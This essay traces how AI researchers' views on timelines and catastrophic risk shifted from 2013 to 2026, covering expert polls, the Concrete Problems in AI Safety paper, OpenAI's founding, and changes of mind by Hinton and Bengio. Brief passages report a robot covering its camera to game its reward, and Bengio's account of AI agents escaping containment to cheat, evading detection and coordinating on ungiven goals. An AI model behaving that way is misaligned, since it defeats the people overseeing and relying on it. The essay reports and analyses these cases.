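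The list disproved the claim that no serious researcher was worried, but it could not show how many were, because Alexander had gone looking for them. His "and/or" also grouped together people with quite different views. The roboticist Hans Moravec expected machines to surpass people by 2050 and welcomed them as humanity's heirs. Andrew Davison, who worked on robot vision, thought superhuman AI might come within 20 or 30 years but declined to say whether that would be good or bad. Their forecasts are evidence about when such AI might arrive, but little evidence about whether it would be dangerous.

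Alexander thought that competing lists settled nothing. He mainly argued that the two sides recommended almost the same thing. Both sceptics and believers said that nobody should panic or ban AI research, but that a few bright people might look into the problem. LeCun had said that even a very unlikely and distant danger called for thought and "precautionary measures", like the ethics panels that biologists set up before genetic engineering was common. Horvitz thought that the stakes justified some effort even if the chance was small. Alexander also pointed out that Bostrom and Muehlhauser expected human-level AI later than the typical respondent in the Müller–Bostrom poll did, so the believers were not simply people who expected it early.

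Scott Alexander was right about LeCun and Horvitz, who were concerned sceptics on this evidence. But they were among the most accommodating sceptics he could have chosen. Feigenbaum thought the discussion itself ridiculous, and Pat Hayes had told Alexander Kruel that the chance of extinction was zero. Scott Alexander's phrase "a few bright people" could also mean only a handful of grants, whereas Krueger wanted a radical shift of research towards AI risk. Scott Alexander acknowledged serious differences over how fast people needed to act. He attributed them to disagreement about whether AI might improve so suddenly that there would be no time to prepare, and he thought few of the researchers who had opinions on the matter understood that possibility.

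### Etzioni's poll and the reply

In September 2016 Etzioni tried to settle the matter with a new poll. He objected that the Müller–Bostrom results came largely from people at specialised conferences, and he wanted to ask the field's leaders. AAAI sent his question to 193 of its fellows, whom it elects for their contributions to AI. Etzioni used Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked the fellows when they thought it would be achieved. Eighty of them (41%) replied.

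| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni added the last two rows and wrote that 92.5% considered superintelligence beyond the foreseeable horizon. MIT Technology Review published his article under a headline stating that the experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity.

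Etzioni's sample was better than most, since 80 fellows answered, nearly three times as many as the 29 from the TOP100, and the response rate was higher. But he had not asked them about threats to humanity. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who studied AI, and Stuart Russell made this their main objection when they replied in the same magazine in November. Russell had taken part in the poll and ticked "more than 25 years". Etzioni's reading therefore counted his answer as evidence that nobody needed to worry, although Russell was one of the best-known advocates of safety research.

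Dafoe and Russell also argued that the results agreed with the earlier poll. In the TOP100 group, the median date for an even chance of HLMI was 2050, which was more than 25 years away, and superintelligence would come later. They added a figure missing from Müller and Bostrom's published tables. More than half of the TOP100 respondents had put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 15% or more, so the figure could not be the product of a few very frightened people.

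Because each fellow ticked a single box, the poll also didn't record how likely they thought superintelligence was within 25 years. Suppose one of them held the median TOP100 view on every question: a 10% chance of HLMI by 2024, a 50% chance by 2050, and, once HLMI arrived, a 5% chance of superintelligence within two years and a 50% chance within thirty. If the chances rise evenly between those points, this fellow would give superintelligence about an 8% chance of arriving by 2041, 25 years after the poll. They would still tick "more than 25 years", as would someone who put the chance at one in a million.

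A distant date is also no reason to wait if the safety work will take decades. Dafoe and Russell compared this to climate change, where much of the expected damage is also more than 25 years away.

Part of Etzioni's result still holds, because Dafoe and Russell could not count the quarter of fellows who answered "never" as support for their view. In the Müller–Bostrom poll, only about one respondent in six said "never", even when asked for a date by which HLMI would be 90% likely. Etzioni asked about a target that was harder to reach, which may explain some of the difference. Still, a substantial minority of the field's most honoured researchers rejected the premise of the case for alarm.

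### Safety as a machine-learning problem

While Etzioni and his critics argued about dates, other researchers tried to make the case for safety research depend less on them. In June 2016 Dario Amodei, Jacob Steinhardt and four others published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Amodei and Steinhardt had criticised Yudkowsky at the 2013 meeting, and the paper followed Steinhardt's advice to start from the harm that badly engineered systems can do. It defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design, and used the example of a cleaning robot to describe five ways a learning system might cause them.

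The paper named five problems that could arise with the robot. It may knock over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room (side effects), or cover its camera because its reward depends on seeing no mess (reward hacking). It may need more advice than its owner has time to give (scalable oversight), or try mopping an electrical socket to find out what happens (safe exploration). What it learned in an office may also be dangerous in a factory (distributional shift).

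For each of them the authors suggested experiments that people could run with the methods of 2016. To discourage side effects, for example, a designer might subtract a penalty from the robot's reward:

new reward = reward − λ · d(s, s₀),

where d measures how far the room's present state s is from its state s₀ at the start, and λ sets how much the difference matters. If breaking the vase saves the robot one point of time but costs five in penalties, it will go around. But the penalty also gives it a reason to stop people from moving the furniture, since that changes the room too. The authors therefore proposed comparing s with the state the room would be in if the robot had done nothing. That works better, though somebody has to define "nothing" for a robot that is already carrying a tray.

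A cleaning robot that covers its camera so that it sees no mess fails in the same way as Yudkowsky's machine that produced smiles instead of happiness, but on a smaller scale. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" acknowledged the connection and cited Bostrom's book, but argued that accidents could be discussed productively without such extreme scenarios, and that invoking them could lead to needless speculation. A researcher who thought AGI was 200 years away could work on every problem in the paper. Muehlhauser had raised a drawback of this approach in 2014, which was that solutions found by trial and error on a cleaning robot may fail for a machine that resists being switched off.

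"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" cited the open letter and the Puerto Rico agenda, and acknowledged that informal essays by Steinhardt and Paul Christiano, two of its co-authors, had inspired parts of it. These citations and acknowledgements document one way that ideas from the small circle that had argued about safety in 2013 reached machine-learning researchers.

### The founding of OpenAI

John Schulman, who co-wrote the paper, worked at OpenAI, a non-profit laboratory that Musk, the investor Sam Altman and several researchers had announced on 11 December 2015. Its research director was Ilya Sutskever, who had helped win the ImageNet contest. In their founding statement, the founders promised to develop AI for the benefit of everyone, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".

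The statement tied deep learning to general intelligence more directly than the open letter had. It said that early researchers had expected chess to teach them how to build human-level AI, but that each solution had turned out to be less general than people hoped. Deep learning had been surprisingly general, because one technique worked on many problems. The statement said that the limits of AI would probably keep receding, in the extreme case until machines matched people at virtually every intellectual task, but it did not predict when. It also said that the damage human-level AI could do "if built or used incorrectly" was as hard to imagine as the good, and it called for a leading laboratory to be ready that would put everyone's interests above its own.

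Worry about AI risk clearly contributed to OpenAI's founding, though much of the detail comes from Musk's 2024 lawsuit, which accused the company of betraying its mission as a non-profit. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), evidence submitted before the trial shows that Musk and Altman agreed in 2015 to build AI more safely and responsibly than Google and Facebook. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), who covered the trial for the Associated Press, also describe the two men's shared concern for protecting humanity as central to the case.

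On the witness stand, Musk gave a more personal explanation. He said the whole story began when Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, insulted him by calling him a "specieist" for caring more about the survival of humans than of AI (Fortune, 2026). He was testifying a decade later, in a lawsuit that depended on why he had helped to start OpenAI, so the documents from 2015 deserve more weight than his memory.

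The DeepMind sale also contributed to the dispute. Hassabis had hoped to keep the best researchers together in one careful project. In *The Infinity Machine*, a biography of Hassabis quoted in the LessWrong post *Book review*, Sebastian Mallaby writes that Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman attended a meeting of DeepMind's safety board at SpaceX and heard the company's plans. Both then backed OpenAI, and Hassabis believed that they had used what they heard to double-cross him. If his account is accurate, the safety board that DeepMind had demanded helped create its chief rival, and people who shared Legg's worry helped start the race he had feared in 2011.

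OpenAI's founders thought AI should be spread as widely as safety allowed, so that no single company would own it. This plan addressed who would control AI, one of two questions that Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek had distinguished the year before. The other was whether anyone could control AI at all, and the founding statement offered no technical plan for that.

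## Researchers who changed their position and researchers who did not

In 2015, Geoffrey Hinton said he doubted that people could control a machine more intelligent than themselves. Khatchadourian found him talking to Bostrom after the Royal Society meeting. Hinton, who worked for Google, expected AI "no sooner than 2070" and said he was "in the camp that is hopeless", because he thought political systems would use it to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he did the research, Hinton admitted that the prospect of discovery was "too sweet". Khatchadourian asked about control, and Hinton likened it to a child controlling its parents. He said a baby can control its mother because biology has prepared her to respond, but otherwise there was "not a good track record" of less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones.

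Hinton doubted that general intelligence was near, but he was concerned enough about AI's risks to sign the Puerto Rico letter in January 2015, though he was fatalistic about them. In 2023 he sharply shortened his estimate of how long general intelligence would take.

### Hinton's new timescale and old worry

In May 2023 Hinton left Google and began to warn the public about AI. According to ForkLog's *‘Godfather of AI’ leaves Google and warns of risks*, he told the New York Times that he used to think the threat was 30 to 50 years away, or more, but no longer thought so. Hamilton (2023), in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter*, quotes him as saying he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people.

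His reason was a comparison between language models and the brain. He estimated that the network behind ChatGPT had between 500 billion and a trillion connections, while a brain has about 100 trillion. Yet he thought GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, contained hundreds of times more knowledge than any one person has. He suggested that it might have a "much better learning algorithm" than the brain.

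That inference is shaky because the models were trained on far more text than a person could read, so a model could contain more knowledge than a person and still learn less from each sentence. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would get through about 3 billion words in 70 years. By 2023, developers were training large language models on hundreds of times as much text.

Hinton's other argument, which doesn't depend on a better algorithm, is that copies of a digital network can share what they learn. Developers can run many identical copies, give each one different data, and combine the resulting changes to the weights, so that every copy has what all the others learned. People have to pass on knowledge in sentences, which Hinton called "a long, painful process" in a talk reported in Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. Digital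 machines already had this advantage in 2015, but the new language models apparently persuaded him that it mattered more than the brain's extra connections.

By June 2026 Hinton put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within 30 years at 10% to 20%, and expected AI to surpass human intelligence in his own lifetime, as Lichtenberg (2026), in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*, reports. He was 78. The risk is a product of two chances:

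P(extinction within 30 years) = P(such machines exist in time) × P(extinction if they do).

If Hinton is nearly sure that the machines will exist in time, he must put the chance that people then fail to control them at about 10% to 20%. In 2015 he ruled out AI before 2070, so the overall risk for the 30 years to 2045 was close to zero by his estimate, however likely he thought a loss of control would be once the machines existed. A change in the date he expected could therefore have led him from a gloomy remark over drinks to a public campaign, even if his opinion about control had stayed the same.

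At a lecture in Toronto in November 2026, Hinton said that nature offers few examples of a less intelligent system controlling more intelligent ones, which is nearly what he had told Khatchadourian in 2015. *‘Sock puppets’* (Field, 2026) also reports him telling the audience that throughout his career he and his peers had assumed it would be good for neural networks to become more intelligent than people. This fits badly with his 2015 remarks. Perhaps he was describing the general mood of the field, or had forgotten how pessimistic he already was in 2015.

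Hinton's new forecasts are less precise than some reports suggest. The Future of Life Institute has written that Hinton and Bengio expect superintelligence "in as little as five years", but that is the early end of a range. In June 2026 Hinton expected AI to surpass the best mathematicians within a decade and thought it might take 20 years to match Einstein.

Hinton also thought language models could improve without much more data. A model can derive a conclusion from some of its claims, and if that conclusion contradicts another of its claims, at least one of the claims or steps must be wrong. The model can then be trained to remove the contradiction. This is a plausible way to get more out of existing data, but a contradiction doesn't show which claim is wrong, and a model could become consistent about something false. In mathematics a program can check each step, which may be why Hinton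 expected the fastest progress there.

In September 2026 Hinton briefed US senators. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, quotes his warning that even without a malicious user, an AI "may derive subgoals" that lead it to want to get rid of people. Omohundro had made much the same argument before deep learning succeeded, and Yudkowsky relied on it in 2013. Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, reports that Hinton joined 400 scientists in October in calling for a global body to contain AI.

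### Bengio's two explanations

Yoshua Bengio told his students and the press in 2015 and 2016 that people overestimated AI, but he changed his mind after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. TIME describes his first reaction as "visceral" and reports that he needed all winter and much of the spring to adjust to how quickly AI could surpass people. When Hinton left Google, AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia* still reported that neither Bengio nor LeCun quite agreed with him.

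That August Bengio published an essay, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He wrote that for most of his career he had not thought about harmful uses of his research, because the results "seemed so far from human capabilities" and the work was only academic. He now considered this "wrong and short-sighted", and thought he had paid too little attention to the possibility of losing control of superhuman machines.

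His explanation in October 2026 was harsher. In an open letter to AI researchers, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, he wrote that he had fallen into "the trap of motivated reasoning" and believed what he needed to believe to continue the work he loved. He used to tell himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that other people would find a solution in time, until ChatGPT made it impossible to keep believing this.

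Both explanations can be true, since a person who wants a danger to be remote will readily accept evidence that it is. But the letter is an appeal to employees of leading AI companies to resign, and Bengio's confession encourages them to look for the same self-deception in themselves. The 2023 essay is closer to the events and probably a better guide to them, though he had already changed his mind by then. Motivated reasoning could also explain almost anyone's views. A critic could say that Bengio, who now runs an AI safety institute, has an interest in believing in the danger.

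Bengio's *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives several reasons to take these risks seriously. Superhuman abilities might come within a few years, though they might also take decades, and digital machines have advantages over biological ones. He thought that even a small probability of catastrophe deserved attention because so much was at stake, and wrote that he would "really like to be convinced that we need not worry". He also mentioned that he had been interested in the topic for about a decade, or since roughly 2013, when Krueger arrived in his laboratory and concluded that most people there had not thought about it.

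In 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build advanced AI that people can trust. It has received CAN$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). He also chairs the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which more than 100 experts contributed. Countries that attended a summit at Bletchley, England, commissioned the series.

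ChatGPT had changed Bengio's opinion about how soon superhuman AI might come, but by itself it did little to show whether such a machine would obey anyone. By the autumn of 2026 he was citing incidents that bear directly on the danger, although the machines involved were well short of the superintelligence he feared most. In September, *AI Is at a Turning Point* (Bengio, 2026) described recent security incidents as "a real-world preview" of losing control. Two days later, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, he wrote that AI agents had escaped containment to cheat on their tasks, tried to avoid detection, and worked together towards goals that nobody had given them. In late November he told CBS News that people were "racing towards huge dangers".

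### The 2023 statement on extinction

In May 2023, Hinton and Bengio headed the list of signatories to a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. LeCun did not sign it. David Krueger, by then a professor, says he initiated the statement. The newsletter Obsolete reports that hundreds of researchers and other prominent people signed, and that the next signatories after Hinton and Bengio were Sam Altman of OpenAI and the heads of other leading AI laboratories. Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei were among them.

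The Puerto Rico letter of 2015 had avoided the word "extinction", and Krueger had complained at the time that its research agenda lacked urgency. Eight years later, senior people were willing to sign a statement that used the word. The letter had recommended a programme of research, but the statement proposed no remedy and gave no date for the danger. Someone who thought AGI was a century away could therefore sign it, as could the head of a company that intended to build AGI as fast as possible.

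Two months earlier, another letter had asked laboratories to stop training their most powerful models for at least six months. More than 27,000 people had signed it by the time Brown wrote about Hinton's resignation. Hinton said at MIT Technology Review's conference that stopping might be rational, but that it was naive to expect competing companies and countries to do it. Researchers who agreed in 2023 about the danger of extinction therefore did not necessarily agree about slowing down.

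### Amodei as critic and chief executive

Dario Amodei's concern about safety has changed less than his job. In October 2013 he spent much of a day questioning MIRI's strategy. He found some of Yudkowsky's disaster scenarios implausible, but he never claimed that advanced AI would be harmless. Three years later he co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. He now runs Anthropic, one of the companies with the most capable models.

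In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei outlined laws for the leading laboratories. He wants mandatory risk assessments, tests by outsiders, evaluators stationed inside the companies, and government authority to block risky training. He also wants companies to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before they let a much stronger model help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

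The waiting period addresses Yudkowsky's 2013 fear that machines could improve machines faster than people could check the results. But Amodei's proposals still reflect part of his old disagreement with MIRI. A delay for testing is useful only if tests reveal how a model will behave later, and Yudkowsky doubted that they would. Amodei was more hopeful that people could find out what a machine was planning, and his proposed laws would give evaluators time and access to try.

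A chief executive has commercial reasons both to warn about AI and to play down its dangers. Warnings can make a product sound powerful, and strict rules may be harder for a small rival to meet. But a compulsory delay would slow Anthropic down too, and talk of catastrophe may frighten customers and shareholders. Just after Anthropic's stock-market launch, Kennedy (2026) remarked in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* that the company's new investors could not say Amodei had failed to warn them. Hinton told her he was pleased by the warnings.

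The 2013 transcript predates Anthropic, so the company cannot have created Amodei's interest in safety, though it may have affected his choice of remedies. He thinks people should build powerful AI carefully and with supervision, and he leads a company that does so. Bengio shares much of his worry but wants employees who put safety first to leave such companies.

### Why LeCun and Marcus stayed where they were

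LeCun and Marcus saw the same language models as Hinton and Bengio but changed their minds much less. In January 2026 LeCun still held that current AI systems lack an understanding of the physical world, which he considered essential. The success of training on text surprised him and changed part of his view, but he didn't think skill with words showed that a machine understands objects. Hinton gave much more weight to GPT-4's common-sense reasoning.

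The researchers disagreed about danger partly because they disagreed about when AI would reach human ability. LeCun argued in 2015 that this was too far off to worry about "just now". If today's methods can't produce such AI, he has no need to change that conclusion, however impressive new language models are.

Marcus also doubts that larger language models will be enough. After Hinton spoke in mid-2026 of creating "beings" much smarter than people, Marcus objected on his Substack that researchers were creating "interactive fiction" that learns to predict the language of real beings. He added that Pope Leo XIV, who had said that true comprehension comes from experience, appeared to understand AI better than Hinton. Lichtenberg concluded that if Hinton is wrong about creating beings, "much of the urgency deflates".

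Marcus disputed whether machines have minds or experiences, but this is consistent with concern about AI, because an AI that breaks into a computer does the same damage if it experiences nothing. His own warning in 2013 didn't assume that computers would be conscious. In 2023 he signed the letter that asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. He has remained a concerned sceptic throughout, which shows that a researcher can expect general intelligence to take a long time and still worry about it.

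### Did shorter timescales produce the concern?

The table compares what the five said about timing and about danger in the two periods.

| Person | Timing, 2013–16 | Timing, 2023–26 | Danger, 2013–16 | Danger, 2023–26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | No sooner than 2070 | Within his lifetime | Doubted that people could control AI | 10–20% chance of extinction within 30 years |
| Bengio | People overestimated progress | Possibly a few years | More worried about misuse and jobs | Fears loss of control and extinction |
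| Amodei | No date for AGI | Wants delays before models help build stronger ones | Took safety seriously, doubted some scenarios | Wants power to block risky training |
| LeCun | A long way off | Current methods lack something essential | No reason to worry yet | Disagreed with Hinton |
| Marcus | Around 2050 or later | Doubts that scaling is enough | Risk could not be dismissed | Signed the call for a pause |

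Hinton was already concerned when his timescale shortened, and the change made his concern urgent. Paul Christiano's case is similar. He already cared about AI risk when he criticised Kruel's questions, and in November 2026, speaking with Hinton in Toronto, he told the audience he saw a "high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. Bengio fits the other account better, since his timescale shortened and his fear of losing control grew in the same few months.

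Expecting general intelligence soon was not enough by itself to alarm researchers. Monica Anderson, who was among the respondents to Kruel who expected it soonest, saw no risk of extinction. Shane Legg was worried in 2011 and hardly changed his forecast afterwards, so a revised timescale does not explain his concern.

The simplest explanation for the changes is that new evidence arrived. Hinton and Bengio both say so, and in September 2026 they joined more than 20 researchers in warning that automated AI research could cause an intelligence explosion. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) lists Eric Horvitz among its authors. He chaired the 2009 Asilomar panel, most of whose members were sceptical of an intelligence explosion. The paper cites figures from Anthropic, where AI's share of approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Between March and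 August, the share of research and development work that AI did with only light supervision rose from 1% to 26%.

The figures give the old sceptics a reason to reconsider, but they don't show that an explosion has begun. If AI did 26% of the work in no time at all and the rest took as long as before, research would speed up by a factor of only

1 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35.

The paper raises a concern about what happens as the share approaches 100%. Horvitz's signature is also weaker evidence that he changed his mind than it seems, because the panel's report summarised its members' views and he had always thought extreme scenarios were worth studying.

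Changes of employer explain less than one might expect, because Hinton and Bengio, at least, seem to have changed their views before they changed jobs. Hamilton reports that Hinton resigned from Google so that he could speak freely, though Hinton also mentioned his age and said Google had done nothing wrong. Google had not stopped him from telling a journalist in 2015 that he felt hopeless about AI. Bengio was still a professor in Montreal when he changed his mind, and he founded LawZero two years later. LeCun left Meta, Facebook's parent company, at the end of 2025 and did not change his opinions.

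Some junior researchers may well have been worried all along and kept quiet until they felt free to speak, since Krueger remembers mockery and a taboo. This explanation seems to fit Bengio and Hinton less well. Bengio argued against the alarmists on an internal mailing list and in person, where hiding a worry would have brought him little benefit. Hinton said what he thought in 2015, and nobody paid much attention. Famous professors also have the least to fear from ridicule, so they are a poor group for studying the effects of social permission.

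The timing doesn't help to separate these explanations, because researchers received striking new evidence and saw respected colleagues speak out within the same period of about six months. ChatGPT was released in November 2022. GPT-4 and the pause letter followed in March 2023, and Hinton's resignation and the extinction statement in May.

More famous examples would add surprisingly little. Suppose a prominent researcher had an 80% chance of becoming publicly alarmed if new evidence was the main cause, and a 70% chance if social permission was. These numbers are invented, but the two chances are probably close, because both explanations predict a wave of warnings in 2023. Five independent converts would then multiply the odds in favour of new evidence by

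(0.8 / 0.7)⁵ ≈ 1.9,

which is enough to turn even odds into roughly two to one. The real cases provide even less, because the people involved know one another. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Hinton's resignation may itself have made it easier for Bengio to speak. Journalists also prefer a pioneer who regrets his life's work to one who looked at ChatGPT and carried on as before. Surveys that put the same questions to many less famous researchers before and after 2022 avoid most of these problems.

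## How the expectations of 2013 compare with later surveys and events

Researchers less famous than Hinton and Bengio also changed their forecasts after ChatGPT. AI Impacts surveyed large numbers of AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Katja Grace, who led all four surveys, describes them in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Between 2022 and 2023, the date by which respondents saw a 50% chance of advanced AI moved more than a decade earlier, but their estimates of the likelihood of catastrophe hardly changed.

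### How the dates moved

In 2016 Grace's team wrote to 1,634 people who had published at two machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. The team kept the term "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) from the 2012–13 poll but made the definition much harder to meet. Müller and Bostrom had asked about a machine that could do most professions as well as a typical human. Grace's team asked about machines that could do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers", as Scott Alexander noted in a review reprinted in Slate Star Codex Abridged (2017).

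The team also asked when machines could be built to do the work of any occupation better and more cheaply than people. The table gives the years by which respondents collectively saw a 50% chance of each.

| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2062 | 2139 | 77 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

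A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so the two dates should be close together, but the gap between them is larger than any change from one survey to the next. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists such wording effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys. No single year in the table is very reliable, but the changes between surveys are more informative because the wording stayed almost the same.

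*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, 2024) reports that from 2016 to 2022, the forecast date for AI doing every task moved by only two years, and the date for every occupation moved 25 years further away. Over the next fourteen months, in which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, the dates moved 13 and 48 years closer, respectively. This is better evidence than Hinton's resignation that the new systems changed people's minds, because researchers have less reason to fear ridicule when they fill in a questionnaire than when they speak to a newspaper.

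Some of the change may come from asking different people, though, because AI Impacts recruited from six conferences and journals in 2023 and from two in 2022. Low response rates are less of a concern than they were in 2013, because the journal version of the 2023 paper found that most groups of researchers replied at similar rates.

In 2013 the TOP100 group gave a median date of 2050 for a 50% chance of a machine that could do most professions. Ten years later a sample almost a hundred times larger gave nearly the same date, 2047, for a far more capable machine, one that could do everything. Individual forecasts varied as widely as before. In 2016 several respondents were practically certain of high-level machine intelligence by 2035, while others gave it a chance of 20% or less by 2100.

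### Whether worry rose as the dates came closer

In 2016, survey respondents gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would be "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example. The median was also 5% in the 2022 survey, as quoted in *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024), and in the *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, based on 2,704 answers.

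Müller and Bostrom published means, not medians, for the question about catastrophe. The mean estimate was 8% among the TOP100 in 2013 and 9% in the 2023 survey, so it had barely changed after ten years of deep learning.

The 5% estimate might not move because the expected date hardly affects it. All these surveys asked people to assume that HLMI exists and then judge how things would turn out. Someone who keeps the same 5% but expects HLMI 13 years sooner will see more danger in the next few decades, as Hinton's change of mind showed. Other estimates became more pessimistic between 2016 and 2023. The estimate for an "extremely good" outcome fell from 20% to 10%, and the estimate for an outcome that was bad on balance rose from 10% to 15%.

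Answers also varied with the wording of the question. In 2023, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. For the version that produced the 51.4% share, the median answer was therefore at least 10%, or at least twice the usual 5%.

In 2016 Grace asked researchers whether safety work should begin early, which Müller and Bostrom had not done. She showed respondents an argument by Stuart Russell that highly capable machines may pursue goals their makers did not intend. Of those who answered, 70% said the argument raised a problem of at least moderate importance, but only 5% put it among the most important in the field. 63% thought working on it now was less valuable than working on other problems in AI. Yet 47% wanted society to give safety research more priority, and only 11% wanted less.

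These answers are compatible because hardly anyone worked on safety in 2016. A researcher could want the field to grow and still think that most colleagues should work on something else. Many respondents were both concerned and sceptical, a position that newspapers rarely reported in 2015.

Alexander tried to estimate how many respondents had reason for alarm. About half gave HLMI at least a 10% chance within ten years, about 40% thought the argument for an intelligence explosion more likely right than wrong, and 70% accepted Russell's point. Multiplying gives

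0.5 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 14%.

The calculation is correct only if the three opinions are independent, and he had no individual answers to check this. He did cite earlier research in which short timescales and high estimates of risk were only modestly correlated. Kruel's interviews suggest the same.

A survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that those who knew least about the main ideas of AI safety were the least concerned. As with the audience at the Oxford conferences in 2012, the correlation can't show whether studying the arguments makes people worry or worry leads them to study the arguments.

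Researchers' opinions on policy may have changed more than their estimates of risk. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey of AI researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. This result isn't directly comparable with the earlier 5% risk estimate, because a person may want to slow development because of a one-in-twenty risk or to protect jobs.

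### Why experts disagreed about the limits of deep learning

None of these surveys asked people for their reasons. Carla Zoe Cremer, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, did when she interviewed 25 experts in 2019 and early 2020. Fifteen worked in machine learning or elsewhere in computer science, and the others came from psychology, philosophy, mathematics, neuroscience and engineering. She asked what might prevent deep learning from producing a machine that performs like an average adult on tests of the mental skills needed for paid work. She didn't ask for dates. Because she chose people for the variety of their arguments, her results don't show how common any opinion was.

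The experts named 40 limitations. Cremer then looked for questions that optimists and pessimists both used to support opposite conclusions, and she found five:

- whether neural networks form abstract ideas
- whether their success on test data shows that they generalise well
- whether they can learn compact models of cause and effect
- whether long-term planning will emerge if the training environment is complex enough
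- whether a system has to act on the world in order to learn about it.

Everyone agreed that deep learning was useful. One optimist thought that existing techniques would certainly work given "evolutionary amounts of compute", meaning computing power on the scale that evolution used. A pessimist had a "hunch" that deep learning "isn't going anywhere", because it worked best on clearly defined tasks with large amounts of labelled data, and most things people care about lack both. The optimists expected missing skills to appear as networks grew, while the pessimists thought a new idea was needed first.

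Marcus's 2012 list of gaps included both abstraction and causation. Seven years of results had not settled the dispute over either, because each side could fit the results into what it already believed. When a network failed at grammar, one person could see proof of a missing insight, while another could see a network that was still too small. Each side also thought its own view accounted better for uncertainty.

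Cremer finished her interviews just before OpenAI released GPT-3, its first very large language model, in mid-2020. By 2023 one reader of her list thought that most of the barriers had been overcome, citing the supposed inability of networks to build and analyse grammatical sentences. Another reader, writing after GPT-3, still considered the amount of data the networks needed a serious obstacle, along with their poor performance on data unlike their training data. Cremer replied to critics that neither side based its position on recent results alone, and that some of the underlying views of intelligence could not yet be tested.

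The optimists were clearly right about grammar. But a list of specific limitations is useful whoever turns out to be right, because people can check its items one at a time instead of having to wait for the predicted date of general intelligence.

### What the old forecasts implied for 2026

A forecast with several dates can be checked a little earlier, since it also gives a probability for the years in between. The simplest way to find it is to draw a straight line from the 10% year to the 50% year:

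P(by year y) = 10% + 40% × (y − y₁₀) / (y₅₀ − y₁₀).

For the poll as a whole the two years were 2022 and 2040, so the chance of HLMI by 2026 was

10% + 40% × 4 / 18 ≈ 19%.

The table applies the same formula to the poll and to several of the people Kruel interviewed.

| Forecast | 10% year | 50% year | Chance by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loosemore | 2015 | 2020 | over 90% |
| Anderson | 2020 | 2026 | 50% |
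| Legg | 2018 | 2028 | 42% |
| Orseau | 2017 | 2032 | 34% |
| Hall and Wang | 2020 | 2030 | 34% |
| Poll, all groups | 2022 | 2040 | 19% |
| Poll, TOP100 | 2024 | 2050 | 13% |
| Nilsson | 2030 | 2050 | under 10% |
| Korb | 2050 | 2200 | under 10% |

Loosemore's figure is above 90% because he gave 2025 as the year by which the probability would reach 90%. The straight line is crude, but it makes little difference to Legg's figure, since the lopsided bell curve he published at the end of 2011 gives 43% for the end of 2026.

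Whether HLMI has arrived depends on the definition. The nearest thing to a direct measurement is the *Remote Labor Index*, which covers only part of HLMI. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025. They gave AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counted how often the result was at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, that its newest model had reached 41.3%.

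That is an enormous rise for thirteen months, though it is still less than half of the projects. Remote freelance work also excludes work that needs hands or a physical presence, such as nursing or plumbing, and a job involves more than a series of separate projects. The comparison is harsh in one respect, because it compares AI with a professional whom a client chose for the task. On balance, HLMI in the 2013 sense had not arrived by December 2026. Several people had correctly warned Kruel that machines would never match humans evenly across tasks. AI now proves theorems that no human could, but it still fails at many ordinary freelance projects.

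The absence of HLMI doesn't refute anyone in the table. A person who gives an event a 42% chance also gives a 58% chance that it won't happen. To compare two forecasts, one can divide the probabilities they gave to what actually occurred. Legg gave 58% to non-arrival by 2026 and the poll gave 81%, so non-arrival favours the poll by

81 / 58 ≈ 1.4.

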